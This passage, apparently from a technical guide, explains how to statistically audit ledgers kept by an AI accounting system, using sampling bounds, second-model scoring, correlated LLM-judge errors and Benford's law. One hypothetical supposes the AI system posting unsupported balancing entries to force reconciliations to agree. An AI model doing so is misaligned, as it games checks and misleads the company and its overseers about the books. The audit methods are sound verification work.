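Introductory statistics courses teach a simpler upper bound, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. This bound assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve (the normal approximation), but they don't when errors are rare.

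With one taint of 0.4 among 300 selections, the estimate is $66,667 and the standard error is also about $66,667. The bound would be $176,000, and the account would pass comfortably. With no errors in the sample, the standard error and the bound are both zero, even though 300 clean selections don't prove that the other entries contain no errors.

Suppose 1% of the dollars are completely misstated, which puts the company exactly at its limit of $500,000. A sample of 300 dollars will contain three misstated ones on average, but about 20% of the time it will contain one or none. In both cases, the normal bound is below $500,000, so the test would pass the account in about one month out of five, when it should pass it at most 5% of the time.

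The same problem appears in real audit data. The accounting researchers Neter and Loebbecke built test populations from such data in the 1970s and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each. One of their methods scaled up the average error in the sample to the whole population. Its intervals should have contained the true amount 95.4% of the time. In the four populations that *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* tabulates, with an error rate of 0.5%, they did so only 21% to 31% of the time. The main reason is that about 61% of samples of 100 contain no errors at that rate, which reduces the interval to a single point at zero.

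The normal approximation improves only slowly as the sample grows. The panel reports calculations by Frost and Tamura for errors that always overstate the books. The true misstatement should exceed the upper end of a 95% interval 2.5% of the time. With the normal approximation, when 1% of items are wrong, it does so 48.5% of the time in samples of 100 and 14.4% of the time in samples of 800.

An auditor can also estimate the total without using the recorded amounts, by multiplying the average correct amount in the sample by the number of entries. This method gives a nonzero margin of error even when every sampled entry is correct, but the margin is very large because entries vary so much in size. In Neter and Loebbecke's populations, the estimate's typical error was 18% to 36% of the total. For the invented company, that would be at least $9 million, against a limit of $500,000.

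### How cautious is the Stringer bound?

The Stringer bound, by contrast, is usually too high. In *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, Berger, Chiodini and Zenga compared several methods on simulated accounts. When errors only overstated the books, the Stringer bound was at or above the true misstatement in close to 100% of samples in most settings, although its stated confidence was 95%. The normal bound was at or above it in as few as 78% of samples. That percentage would have been even lower if they had included samples without errors, in which the normal bound is zero and therefore too low.

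Much of the excess comes from the basic allowance, which treats every dollar of undetected error as completely wrong. Berger and colleagues compared each average bound with the 95th percentile of the estimates from repeated samples. The average Stringer bound was almost four times that percentile when 2% of items were wrong by 10% to 30% of their value and the samples had 100 selections. It was only 8% higher than the percentile when 10% of items were wrong by 50% to 70% and the samples had 500 selections. The allowance may be reasonable for an AI system that often picks the wrong account, where the taint is 1, but it will be far too large for one that mostly misreads small tax amounts, and the company will spend time investigating books that are within its limit.

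The formula's theoretical basis is weaker than its wide use suggests. The panel knew of no proof that the bound always achieves its stated confidence, and wrote that nobody had satisfactorily explained the formula. Later mathematical work, cited by Berger and colleagues, showed that the bound is conservative in large samples. For samples of ordinary size, the evidence is plentiful but comes mainly from simulations.

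Tighter bounds exist, but they have drawbacks of their own. One uses the multinomial distribution to model how many selected dollars have each possible taint. It is considerably lower than Stringer's when the sample contains errors, but it becomes unwieldy to calculate as the number of errors grows. Berger and colleagues' own method had coverage closer to 95% in most of their simulations, but coverage fell to about 86% in the hardest cases with samples of 100. Their method also can't produce a bound from a sample with no errors, which will be a frequent result when the AI system is accurate.

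This caution doesn't extend to understatements, because the standard formula assumes that an entry can't be understated and can be overstated by at most its full recorded amount. Derks, who wrote audit sampling software for the R programming language, lists four published adjustments for understatements. A common approach is to subtract the understatements found in the sample from the bound. In Berger and colleagues' simulations, the adjusted bound sometimes covered the true net misstatement less often than guaranteed. When 2% of items were overstated and 10% understated, the bound from samples of 500 covered it only 68% of the time.

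The company should therefore be careful with accounts payable, where the panel found that errors tend to be understatements. A $10,000 invoice recorded as $1,000 is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be, and an invoice missing from the ledger cannot be selected.

### Using earlier evidence

A company that has checked its system for months can use Bayesian methods to include what it already knows. The checker begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate is before the new sample. The checker then uses the sample to update the prior to a posterior distribution. The upper bound is the error rate below which 95% of the posterior lies.

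If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the result is almost the same as before, and 597 clean entries are enough to support the 0.5% claim. If the company also counts 300 clean entries from earlier months at full weight, it needs only 297 new ones. Full weight is reasonable if the system and its workload have stayed the same. If the vendor has replaced the model since then, the old entries came from a different system and should count for little or nothing.

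Some Bayesian results sound stronger than they are. *Statistical Audit Sampling with R* gives an example with 100 error-free items and a 3% limit on the error rate. It reports a Bayes factor of 669, which means the data are 669 times as likely if the error rate is within the limit as if it is above it. But the flat prior in this example gives only a 3% probability to rates within the limit. Starting from odds of 3 to 97, a factor of 669 gives a posterior probability of about 95% that the rate is within the limit, in line with the ordinary calculation.

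A prior for the money misstated must also describe how large the errors are, and this can decide whether the account passes. One model, by the statisticians Cox and Snell, combines a prior for the error rate with a prior for the average taint. Neter and Godfrey searched for settings that would keep the model's bounds reliable over repeated samples. The panel illustrates one of these, with an expected error rate of 10% and an expected average taint of 40%. For the invented company's 300 selections, with the one taint of 0.4, this setting gives an upper bound of about $344,000. The account passes, although it failed with the Stringer bound of $616,000 on the same data.

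The difference comes entirely from the method and its assumptions, so the company must choose both before it sees the sample. It also needs a reason to believe the prior, because Neter and Godfrey found that the Cox and Snell bound remained sensitive to it even with samples of 500. An average taint of 40% is too low for a system whose typical mistake is a wrong account. The evidence on error sizes in the panel's review comes from decades-old books, mostly from data sets that researchers chose because they contained many errors.

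### Dividing the ledger into strata

In stratified sampling, the checker divides the entries into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. The estimated error rate for the ledger is the average of the error rates found in the samples, weighted by each group's share of all entries. This weighting lets the checker sample some groups more heavily without biasing the estimate.

Grouping entries by amount is often easiest. A checker can, for example, review every entry above $100,000 and sample the rest. Monetary unit sampling has a similar effect without separate groups.

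Dividing the sample by account shows where the errors are, but proving a separate limit for each account takes a much larger sample. With ten accounts of 10,000 entries each, proving a 0.5% limit on the error rate in every account would take about 580 error-free entries per account, or 5,800 in all, compared with 598 for a single claim about the whole ledger. Each account's test also has its own 5% risk of a wrong pass, so if all ten accounts were exactly at their limits, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

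A third option is to separate entries that look suspicious from those that don't, and sample both groups. Gomes da Silva and Carreira (2019), in *Estimating the Proportion of Misstated Records in an Audit Data set*, tested this on simulated ledgers of 5,000 records, using screening rules based on features such as round numbers and unusual digits. When 2% of the records were wrong, their broadest rule flagged 12% of all records. About 87% of the flagged records were correct, and the rule missed roughly a fifth of the wrong ones. The share of flagged records is therefore a bad estimate of the error rate, and the checker has to sample the unflagged records as well. Combining the samples from the two groups gave an unbiased estimate. With 10% of records wrong, the best rule cut the variance of the estimate to about half that of a simple random sample of the same size, but with 2% wrong there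 was little improvement.

The invented company could use the model's confidence instead. Suppose it is low for 5,000 of the 100,000 entries. The checker draws 300 of these and finds 12 wrong, or 4%. The checker also draws 600 of the other 95,000 and finds none wrong. The estimated error rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.2%.

It is harder to say how far the true rate could be above 0.2%. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, reports two intervals for stratified samples like this one. The first uses the usual large-sample formula and would put the company's upper bound at 0.29%, within its limit. But it repeats the mistake of the normal approximation, because it assigns no uncertainty to the confident entries, where the checker found no errors. If 0.4% of those entries were wrong, the overall error rate would be 0.58%, yet a sample of 600 would still contain no errors 9%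 of the time. The second interval makes no assumption about the distribution of errors, so it is very wide. Adapted to this example, it would add nearly five percentage points to the estimate. A compromise is to calculate an exact binomial bound for each group at 97.5% confidence and add the two in proportion to the groups' sizes. This gives an upper bound of about 0.9%, so the company can't yet claim to be within its limit.

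Most of that bound comes from the confident entries because there are so many of them. Even if the company spent 833 hours checking and correcting all 5,000 doubtful entries, it would still need to sample 568 confident entries and find no errors to show that the whole ledger is within 0.5%. That is only 30 fewer entries than a simple random sample would require. Checking the doubtful entries would, however, remove about 200 errors from the books.

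## Can a second model's scores reduce the human checking needed?

A company can have a second AI model score every entry on how likely it is to be wrong, or how badly wrong it is. Scoring is inexpensive enough to cover all 100,000 entries, while people check only a sample. In a favourable case, using the scores with human checks of 1,000 entries gives an estimate as precise as checking about 4,000 entries without them. The scores help much less when the company wants to show that hardly any entries are wrong, and they can't establish an error rate without a human sample.

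### Why flagged entries don't give an error rate

Suppose the second model flags 1,200 of a month's 100,000 entries, and reviewers find that all 1,200 are wrong. The company can then report only that the error rate is at least 1.2%, because nobody has checked the other 98,800 entries.

The figure also depends on the second model, not only on the books. If the company switched to a weaker model that flagged only 300 of the same errors, the reported rate would fall to 0.3% even though the ledger hadn't changed. The simulations in *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) produced biased estimates when an item's chance of entering the audit was related to the quantity the auditors wanted to measure. This happens in practice when, for example, auditors examine the largest companies by default.

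The remedy is stratified sampling, with flagged and unflagged entries as separate groups. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of company filings, did this for passages that language models had labelled. In the larger round of human checking, reviewers read 800 passages: 250 of the 2,929 that the models had flagged, 200 of 447 borderline cases, and 350 of the roughly 22,700 that no model had flagged. Each unflagged passage they read represents about 65 passages, compared with about 12 for a flagged one, so finding one item that the models missed changes the estimate a great deal.

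### Correcting the model's average

The simplest correction needs only an ordinary random sample from the whole ledger:

estimated error rate = model's average over all entries + average of (human answer − model's answer) in the sample

The reviewers and the model both score a wrong entry as 1 and a correct one as 0. In the example, the model's scores average 1.2% over the ledger. Reviewers check 1,000 random entries without seeing the model's flags and find 16 errors. The model had flagged 12 of the 16 and none of the correct entries in the sample. The reviewers' score minus the model's is 1 for each of the four missed errors and 0 for the other 996 entries, an average of 0.4%. Adding this to the model's 1.2% gives an estimate of 1.6%, or about 1,600 wrong entries, which is more than three times the company's limit.

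The reviewers' 16 errors in 1,000 also give 1.6% without any help from the model. The gain is in the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to the next:

- from the human answers alone, √(0.016 × 0.984 / 1,000), or about 0.40 percentage points
- with the correction, √(0.004 × 0.996 / 1,000), or about 0.20 percentage points

To halve the standard error without the model, reviewers would have to check about four times as many entries.

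The estimate improves because the correction removes some of the random variation from sampling. Suppose the sample had included 15 flagged entries instead of 12, all of them wrong, along with the same four errors that the model missed. The reviewers alone would have estimated 1.9%. But the company knows that the model flagged 1.2% of the whole ledger and 1.5% of this sample, so it can correct for the extra flagged entries. The corrected estimate is still 1.2% + 0.4% = 1.6%. Chance now affects it only through the sampled entries on which the reviewers and the model disagree.

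Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator and have used it since the 1970s. It is unbiased however bad the model is, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average mistake, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) explains. Machine-learning researchers know the method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two methods use the same formula to estimate an average.

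The survey version produces estimates about the actual entries in this month's ledger, while prediction-powered inference usually produces estimates about the process that generated them. The survey version is therefore the better choice for a company that wants to know whether this month's books are right. For the company here, the choice changes the standard error by less than 0.01 percentage points.

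### Four disagreements are too few

The standard error of 0.20 points is based on only four disagreements between the reviewers and the model. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would put the errors the model missed at between 0.01% and 0.79% of all entries. The exact binomial interval runs from 0.11% to 1.02%.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated samples with five expected events each and found that the usual 95% interval, which relies on a normal approximation, included the true rate only 87% of the time. The exact interval included it 98% of the time. The standard intervals in *Prediction-Powered Inference* rely on the same approximation, though the method also has versions that do not.

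A safer upper bound is the flag rate plus an exact upper bound on the share of missed errors. Four missed errors in 1,000 entries give 0.91% at 95% confidence, so the total is about 2.1%. This bound remains valid if some flags are false, because the true error rate would only be lower. Without the second model, 16 errors in 1,000 entries give an upper bound of about 2.4%, and reviewers would have to check around 2,200 entries to reach 2.1%. The second model therefore still saves work, but much less than the standard errors suggest.

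### How good the second model has to be

A bad second model leaves the difference estimator unbiased but can make it less precise than an estimate made without the model. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* warns of this and advises investigators to use the estimator only when they expect reasonably good predictions. When errors are rare, the estimator improves precision only if the model's correct flags outnumber its false ones.

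Prediction-powered inference has a later version, PPI++, which deals with this by giving the model a weight, λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (model's average over all entries − model's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight depends on how closely the model's answers follow the human ones. The table shows the effect for three models that each catch 12 of the 16 errors in the sample but differ in how many correct entries they flag.

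| False flags in the sample | Standard error without the model | With λ = 1 | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 points | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| 12 | 0.40 points | 0.40 points | 0.32 points |
| 38 | 0.40 points | 0.64 points | 0.36 points |

When errors are rare, the best weight reduces human checking by roughly the share of flags that are right multiplied by the share of errors that the model flags. For the three models, the reductions are 75%, 38% and 18%. But the company has to estimate the best weight from the same few errors, so the guarantee that the model can't make matters worse holds only in large samples, which is how *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) states it.

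The 75% saving requires a second model that is considerably more accurate than the system it checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can save more than half the human answers if the judging model is no more capable than the model under test. The table's middle row shows why. The second model there is wrong about 16 entries in 1,000 (four missed errors and 12 false flags), the same number as the accounting system. Half its flags are false, so even if it caught every error, the saving would be only 50%. A company with a much better second model might also consider using that model to post the entries.

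In a month with few errors, the second model can also make the company's sample more likely to pass. Suppose 0.1% of entries are wrong, and the company corrects the three-quarters of them that the model flags. It still needs a random sample of 598 entries with no errors to support its 0.5% claim, but the chance of getting one rises from 55% to 86%.

The company must also keep the sample separate from the second model's training. If it tunes the model on the 1,000 human answers and then uses the same answers to measure the model's mistakes, the model will appear more accurate on those entries than on the other 99,000, and the correction will be too small. To fix this, Mozer describes splitting the checked entries so that the company never measures a model's mistakes on the answers that model learned from.

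A correction for the whole ledger can also be badly wrong for a single account. Suppose repairs make up 10,000 of the 100,000 entries and include all 400 or so missed errors. If the model flags 1.2% of entries in every account, adding the overall correction of 0.4 points gives an estimated error rate of 1.6% for each account. The true rate is about 5.2% for repairs and 1.2% for the other accounts. Mozer shows that this kind of bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the company needs a separate correction, and enough checked entries, for each account it wants to report on.

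### Risk-limiting financial audits

The difference estimator can also estimate the total misstatement in money, using predicted misstatements in place of flags. But a few large errors can dominate the total, and the company has to fix the sample size in advance. Shekhar and colleagues designed the risk-limiting financial audit to handle both problems. The name comes from election audits, in which officials draw ballots at random until the evidence for the announced result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

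The audit estimates the misstated fraction, the share of the total recorded value that is wrong. The invented company tolerates a misstated fraction of 1%. The fraction is the sum of each entry's taint multiplied by that entry's share of the total value. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, so an entry overstated by $1,000 and another understated by $1,000 count as $2,000 of misstatement.

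The method assumes that a misstatement never exceeds the recorded value, so every taint lies between 0 and 1. Shekhar and colleagues have recorded sales in mind, where a company can lose at most the amount it recorded. Like the Stringer bound, the method is therefore unsuitable for accounts payable with large understatements, such as a $10,000 invoice recorded as $1,000, where the misstatement is nine times the recorded value.

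The checker draws one unchecked entry at a time, with probability proportional to its recorded value. This resembles monetary unit sampling, except that the checker doesn't need to decide beforehand how many entries to draw.

After each entry, the method updates the same kind of running score as the stop-at-any-time test for error rates, but it keeps one score for each possible value of the misstated fraction. Each score is the money from an imaginary bet against that value, starting with $1. Take the bet against a fraction of 1%, and suppose the checker stakes half the money on the true fraction being lower:

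- A correct entry multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.005.
- An entry with a taint of 1 multiplies it by about 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505.

As in the earlier test, the checker rules out 1% if the money reaches $20. With this stake, that takes 601 correct entries in a row. A checker who stakes almost everything needs only about 300, but would lose nearly all the winnings on a single completely wrong entry. Shekhar and colleagues base each stake on the results of earlier draws.

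The fractions that the bets haven't ruled out form an interval, which usually gets narrower as checking continues. These intervals form a confidence sequence, which means there is at least a 95% chance that all of them, from the first entry to the last, contain the true value, so the checker can stop whenever the result is clear enough. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (*RiLACS*, 2021) introduced confidence sequences to election audits and pointed out that officials may keep counting after the result is confirmed without weakening the guarantee. For the company, a natural place to stop is when the top of the interval drops below 1%.

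Drawing entries in proportion to their dollar misstatement would be the fastest way to estimate the misstated fraction, but nobody knows those amounts in advance. If the second model's scores are close to the true taints, the checker can instead draw entries in proportion to recorded value times score. This is risky when nobody has verified the scores, because an entry with a score of zero would never be drawn.

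Shekhar and colleagues therefore offer a safer option, called control variates, which works with any scores. Each time the checker draws an entry, the method subtracts the average score expected from that draw from the entry's actual score. The result is zero on average whether the scores are good or bad, so adding a multiple of it to the calculation introduces no bias. If high scores go with high taints, the adjustment cancels some of the random variation from sampling, as the difference estimator does. The method sets the size of the adjustment from the entries already checked, so the adjustment shrinks towards zero when the scores turn out to be unrelated to the taints.

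Shekhar and colleagues, whose work PricewaterhouseCoopers funded, tested the method only in simulations. Selection by value needed fewer checks than uniform sampling, and control variates reduced the number further when the scores were accurate. They tested control variates on artificial ledgers of 200 entries, all at least slightly misstated, whereas most entries in a real ledger should have no misstatement. The checking usually stopped when the interval was five percentage points wide. On the invented company's ledger, that would be $2.5 million, five times its tolerable misstatement.

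They also tried the method on real house prices from King County, Washington, with invented misstatements. A machine-learning model generated the "true" taints from features such as the number of bedrooms, and two simpler models used the same features to produce the scores. The correlation between scores and taints was 0.71 for one model and 0.82 for the other. Accounting errors may be harder to predict, because the evidence for them can be in a contract or an email that the second model never receives.

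There seems to be no published trial on a company's actual ledger, though audit firms may have run some privately. The guarantee is mathematical, so it holds without such a trial if the draws are random, the reviewers are right and the taints stay between 0 and 1. A trial would show how much checking the scores save in practice, which the simulations can't show.

### Errors that two models share

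A second model is most useful where the first is wrong, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

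A model is a lenient judge of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and scored more accurate models too low.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. On one set of 400 comparisons, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using a second model from another provider may not help much. On the same comparisons, leading models from different providers had an average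 error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Suppose the accounting system and the second model each get 1.6% of the 100,000 entries wrong, or 1,600 entries. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 26 entries. With an error correlation of 0.56, they would both be wrong on about 900. Sometimes they would pick different wrong accounts, and the disagreement would still show up. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. None of these measurements comes from bookkeeping, so the 900 only illustrates the scale.

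Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli had nine models from seven families classify the relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes they were worth follows from the design effect, the same formula that measures how much information a checker loses by sampling batches of entries:

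9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models in this test are older than the ones Hossain and colleagues used, but the newer models' errors were even more closely correlated.

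A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. Among the 15 models tested on Colombian law, the majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could tell which one without knowing the answers.

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and weaker, openly available ones shared few errors. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the amount of information from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a company that used one to check its ledger would get many false flags, which would reduce the saving in human work.

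There is less evidence on how well language models find accounting errors in particular, and it mostly concerns older models. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-4o on more than 900 financial documents and found that they struggled, especially with complex errors. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4 detected an error in every financial statement with a single planted error, but completed the full audit, including the correction, in only 4.1% of cases. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence because GPT models had planted the errors, and a model may find it easy to spot the kind of mistake it would invent.

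### Guiding the human sample or replacing it

If the company uses the second model's scores to guide a human sample, errors that the two models share make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. But if the scores replace the sample, the estimate leaves out all of those shared errors, and nothing in the output shows that they are missing.

If the accounting system wrongly posts 420 forklift repairs to equipment and the second model agrees each time, a company that relies on the second model alone will count none of these errors. A company that also has people check 1,000 random entries has a 98.5% chance of drawing at least one of the repairs, and will find about four on average. Those count as errors the second model missed, so the correction raises the estimate. For opinion surveys that use AI-generated answers, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) likewise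 treats the random sample as the source of validity and the predictions as a way to make the estimate more precise.

A company can have people check one sample, estimate the model's catch rate from it, and use that rate to correct later flag rates, but the result may be imprecise. In the example, the model caught 12 of 16 errors, or 75%, and dividing the flag rate of 1.2% by 0.75 gives the correct error rate of 1.6%. But with only 16 errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 48% to 93%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 2.5%. The catch rate will also change if the accounting system starts making a different kind of mistake. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's rates of correct and false flags in the estimate, and notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's answers as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb.

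A team can also use scores to choose which entries a person checks against the evidence. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often several judges miss the same false statement, and sends "accept" decisions with a high risk of shared error for checking against sources. An accounting team could do the same with entries that two models approve but that resemble past shared mistakes. This would find and correct more errors per hour than random checking, but the team couldn't use the results to estimate the overall error rate, because the checked entries wouldn't be a random sample.

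Reviewers therefore need time to check both the random sample and the flagged entries. At ten minutes an entry, the 1,000 random entries take about 167 hours and the 1,200 flagged ones take another 200. If there isn't time for everything, the company can leave some flagged entries for later without affecting the estimate. If it shrinks the random sample instead, the estimate becomes less precise, and with no random sample it can count only the errors that the second model can detect.

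## What can digit, trend and outlier tests show without a reference answer?

Digit, trend and outlier tests need no reference answers, so a computer can run them on the whole ledger. Random samples and second-model corrections both need reference answers for some entries. The tests compare the records with an expectation of how often amounts should begin with each digit, how large an account's total should be, or what a typical entry looks like. A mismatch gives the checker a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error, because an unusual entry can be right. The tests can also miss errors in entries that look ordinary.

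### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. The physicist Frank Benford popularised this pattern in 1938 with data on subjects as different as river areas and death rates. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
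| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth shows where the pattern comes from. A balance that grows by 10% a month takes more than seven months to get from $1,000 to $2,000 but only about one month to get from $9,000 to $10,000, so it begins with 1 for much longer than it begins with 9. On a logarithmic scale, $1,000 to $2,000 covers 30.1% of the distance from $1,000 to $10,000, and $100 to $200 covers the same share of the distance from $100 to $1,000. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) explains that Benford's Law follows if the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly.

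Ledger amounts are never spread that evenly, but they often run from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands, which covers several tenfold ranges. An excess of amounts beginning with 1 in one of these ranges tends to offset a shortage in another. This can't happen when amounts fall in a narrow range. For example, if every invoice in an account is between $300 and $700, none begins with 1. The shape of the distribution also matters. According to *A concise proof of Benford's law* (2024), the exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, fits the law well, while the uniform and normal distributions do not.

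### Which accounts follow the law?

Many accounting datasets don't meet the basic conditions for a Benford's law test. Le and Mantelaers, in *Benford's Law and Beyond*, required at least 5,000 entries, values spanning several orders of magnitude, and no built-in minimum, maximum or other constraint on the first digit. Only 36 of their 77 sets of financial transactions qualified.

Even a qualifying dataset can have harmless spikes. In one such dataset, 664 transactions began with the digits 100, far more than expected, and 604 of them were for exactly €100. Most came from payroll, where the company deducted €100 from each employee for the use of company cars and paid some of them €100 back. An auditor examined the transactions and found no fraud.

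In *Using Benford's Law to reveal journal entry irregularities* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022), the accounting professor Mark Nigrini recommends the Benford test for manual entries, such as adjustments and accruals, and advises against it for automated ones. His example is a courier firm whose system records the same $25.35 delivery charge perhaps a million times a day, which produces a huge excess of amounts beginning with 25.

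That division would count everything the invented company's AI system posts as automated. But the courier's entries are a problem because they repeat one price, and an AI system that books invoices from hundreds of suppliers may produce amounts as varied as a human bookkeeper's. The company should decide account by account. Accruals and general purchases are reasonable candidates, while rent, payroll and flat-rate repairs at $1,200 a visit are not.

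### Two measures of deviation

The chi-square test compares the observed and expected share of each digit:

chi-square = number of entries × sum of (observed share − expected share)² / expected share

With nine possible digits, the chi-squared statistic exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time for data that follow Benford's law, so 15.5 is the usual critical value. The mean absolute deviation is a simpler measure, the average size of the gap between observed and expected shares.

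Suppose digit 1 is one percentage point too frequent in the invented company's ledger, digit 2 is one point too rare, and the other digits match Benford's law exactly. The sum in the chi-square formula is 0.01²/0.301 + 0.01²/0.176, or about 0.0009. The mean absolute deviation is 0.02/9, or about 0.0022.

| Entries | Chi-square | Above 15.5? | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | No | 0.0022 |
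| 100,000 | 90 | Yes, by far | 0.0022 |

The chi-square test can miss a deviation from Benford's law in a small ledger and flag the same deviation in a large one. The deviation may also be harmless. If a supplier that sends the company 1,000 invoices a month cut its price from $21 to $19, the change alone would move one percentage point of entries from first digit 2 to first digit 1. Le and Mantelaers avoid the chi-square test because it assumes a random sample, whereas the checker has the whole ledger. No real ledger follows the law perfectly, so a large enough one will always fail the test.

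The mean absolute deviation needs a cutoff of its own. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How much is too much?*, lists the thresholds that Nigrini published in 2012 for first digits:

- below 0.006: close conformity
- 0.006 to 0.012: acceptable conformity
- 0.012 to 0.015: marginally acceptable conformity
- above 0.015: nonconformity

The example's 0.0022 counts as close conformity, which seems sensible for a change in one supplier's price. But fixed thresholds are too strict for small ledgers and very lenient for large ones. In Cano-Rodríguez's simulations, chance alone gave a mean deviation of about 0.007 in samples of 1,000, so even data drawn from the expected distribution would usually miss close conformity. When he replaced a quarter of the amounts in a set of 100,000 with ones whose first digits were all equally likely, the mean deviation was still only 0.0149, which counts as marginally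 acceptable.

Cano-Rodríguez proposes converting any deviation into the share of made-up digits that would produce it, which makes ledgers of different sizes comparable. The price cut in the example would equal roughly 4% made-up digits, although only 1% of the entries changed and all of them were correct. The measure therefore gives the size of a deviation, but the checker still has to find its cause.

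None of these measures is sensitive enough for the company's error limit. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 entries have invented amounts with evenly distributed first digits, and the rest follow Benford's law. The chi-square test would raise an alarm about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if no amounts were invented.

### Spikes and ridges

Nigrini prefers to test the first two digits, from 10 to 99, because a deviation then leaves fewer entries to check. In his collection of 493,621 journal entry amounts from 29 organisations, too many began with 5. Those amounts made up 8.9% of the entries, but nearly all the excess was in amounts beginning with 50, which made up only 2%. He also calculates the threshold as if the ledger had just 2,000 entries, which makes it looser than the standard one, and investigates the largest spikes above it.

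When Nigrini applied this test to 189,470 invoices at an electricity company, the largest spike was at 50. It came from 6,022 payments of exactly $50, which the company explained as refunds of customer deposits. Another spike came from 2,263 invoices for exactly $1,153.35 from two suppliers that delivered several times a day. None of the spikes was vendor fraud, but with so many identical invoices, Nigrini saw a real possibility that the company would pay one twice by mistake. Finding duplicates may be the most practical use of the test for an AI system, because a repeated amount can be a sign that the system has processed a document more than once.

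Fictitious entries can also raise the frequency of a whole range of digits. At HealthSouth, a US healthcare company that overstated its assets and income by billions of dollars, staff created about half a million false entries a year, each below the $5,000 threshold at which auditors would check it. Nigrini simulated this by adding 49,000 amounts between $2,000 and $4,999 to the real entries from the 29 organisations. He then counted runs, which are unbroken series of neighbouring digit pairs that all appear more often, or all less often, than expected. Data that follow the law almost perfectly have about 46 runs, and he treats 35 or fewer as suspicious. The original entries had 37 runs, and the set with the added amounts had 19.

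The test worked in this simulation because the false entries made up about 9% of the enlarged ledger and were concentrated in a narrow range of amounts. If the company's AI system used 500 unsupported balancing entries to force its reconciliations to agree, those entries would make up only 0.5% of the ledger. Their amounts would be whatever differences were left over, which might vary as much as genuine amounts.

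### Errors that leave the digits unchanged

Posting an entry to the wrong account doesn't change its amount. If the AI system books the $1,200 forklift repair as equipment, the ledger still contains an amount beginning with 12, so every digit test on the whole ledger gives the same result as if the repair had been booked correctly. This is true even if the system makes the mistake 420 times.

Testing each account separately can sometimes reveal such errors. Suppose the equipment account has 6,000 other entries in a year, of which about 3.5% begin with 12, as Benford's law predicts. Adding 420 repairs of $1,200 raises that share to almost 10%, a clear spike. But if the repairs had ranged from $80 to $9,000, their digits would have blended in with the rest.

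Posting an invoice in the wrong month does not change the distribution of digits in the year's amounts. Missing entries also change it little, unless the system tends to skip amounts of a particular size.

Wrong amounts can also go undetected. If the system multiplied every amount by 1.2, for instance by adding a 20% tax twice, all the logarithms would shift by the same distance and remain evenly spread, so the ledger would still follow the law. A misplaced decimal point turns $10,000 into $1,000 without changing the first digits. Even deliberate inflation can leave the first digit unchanged. Nigrini points out that amounts of $1,510, $2,204 and $3,100 can each rise by 28.5% and still begin with 1, 2 and 3.

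### Do amounts invented by AI follow the law?

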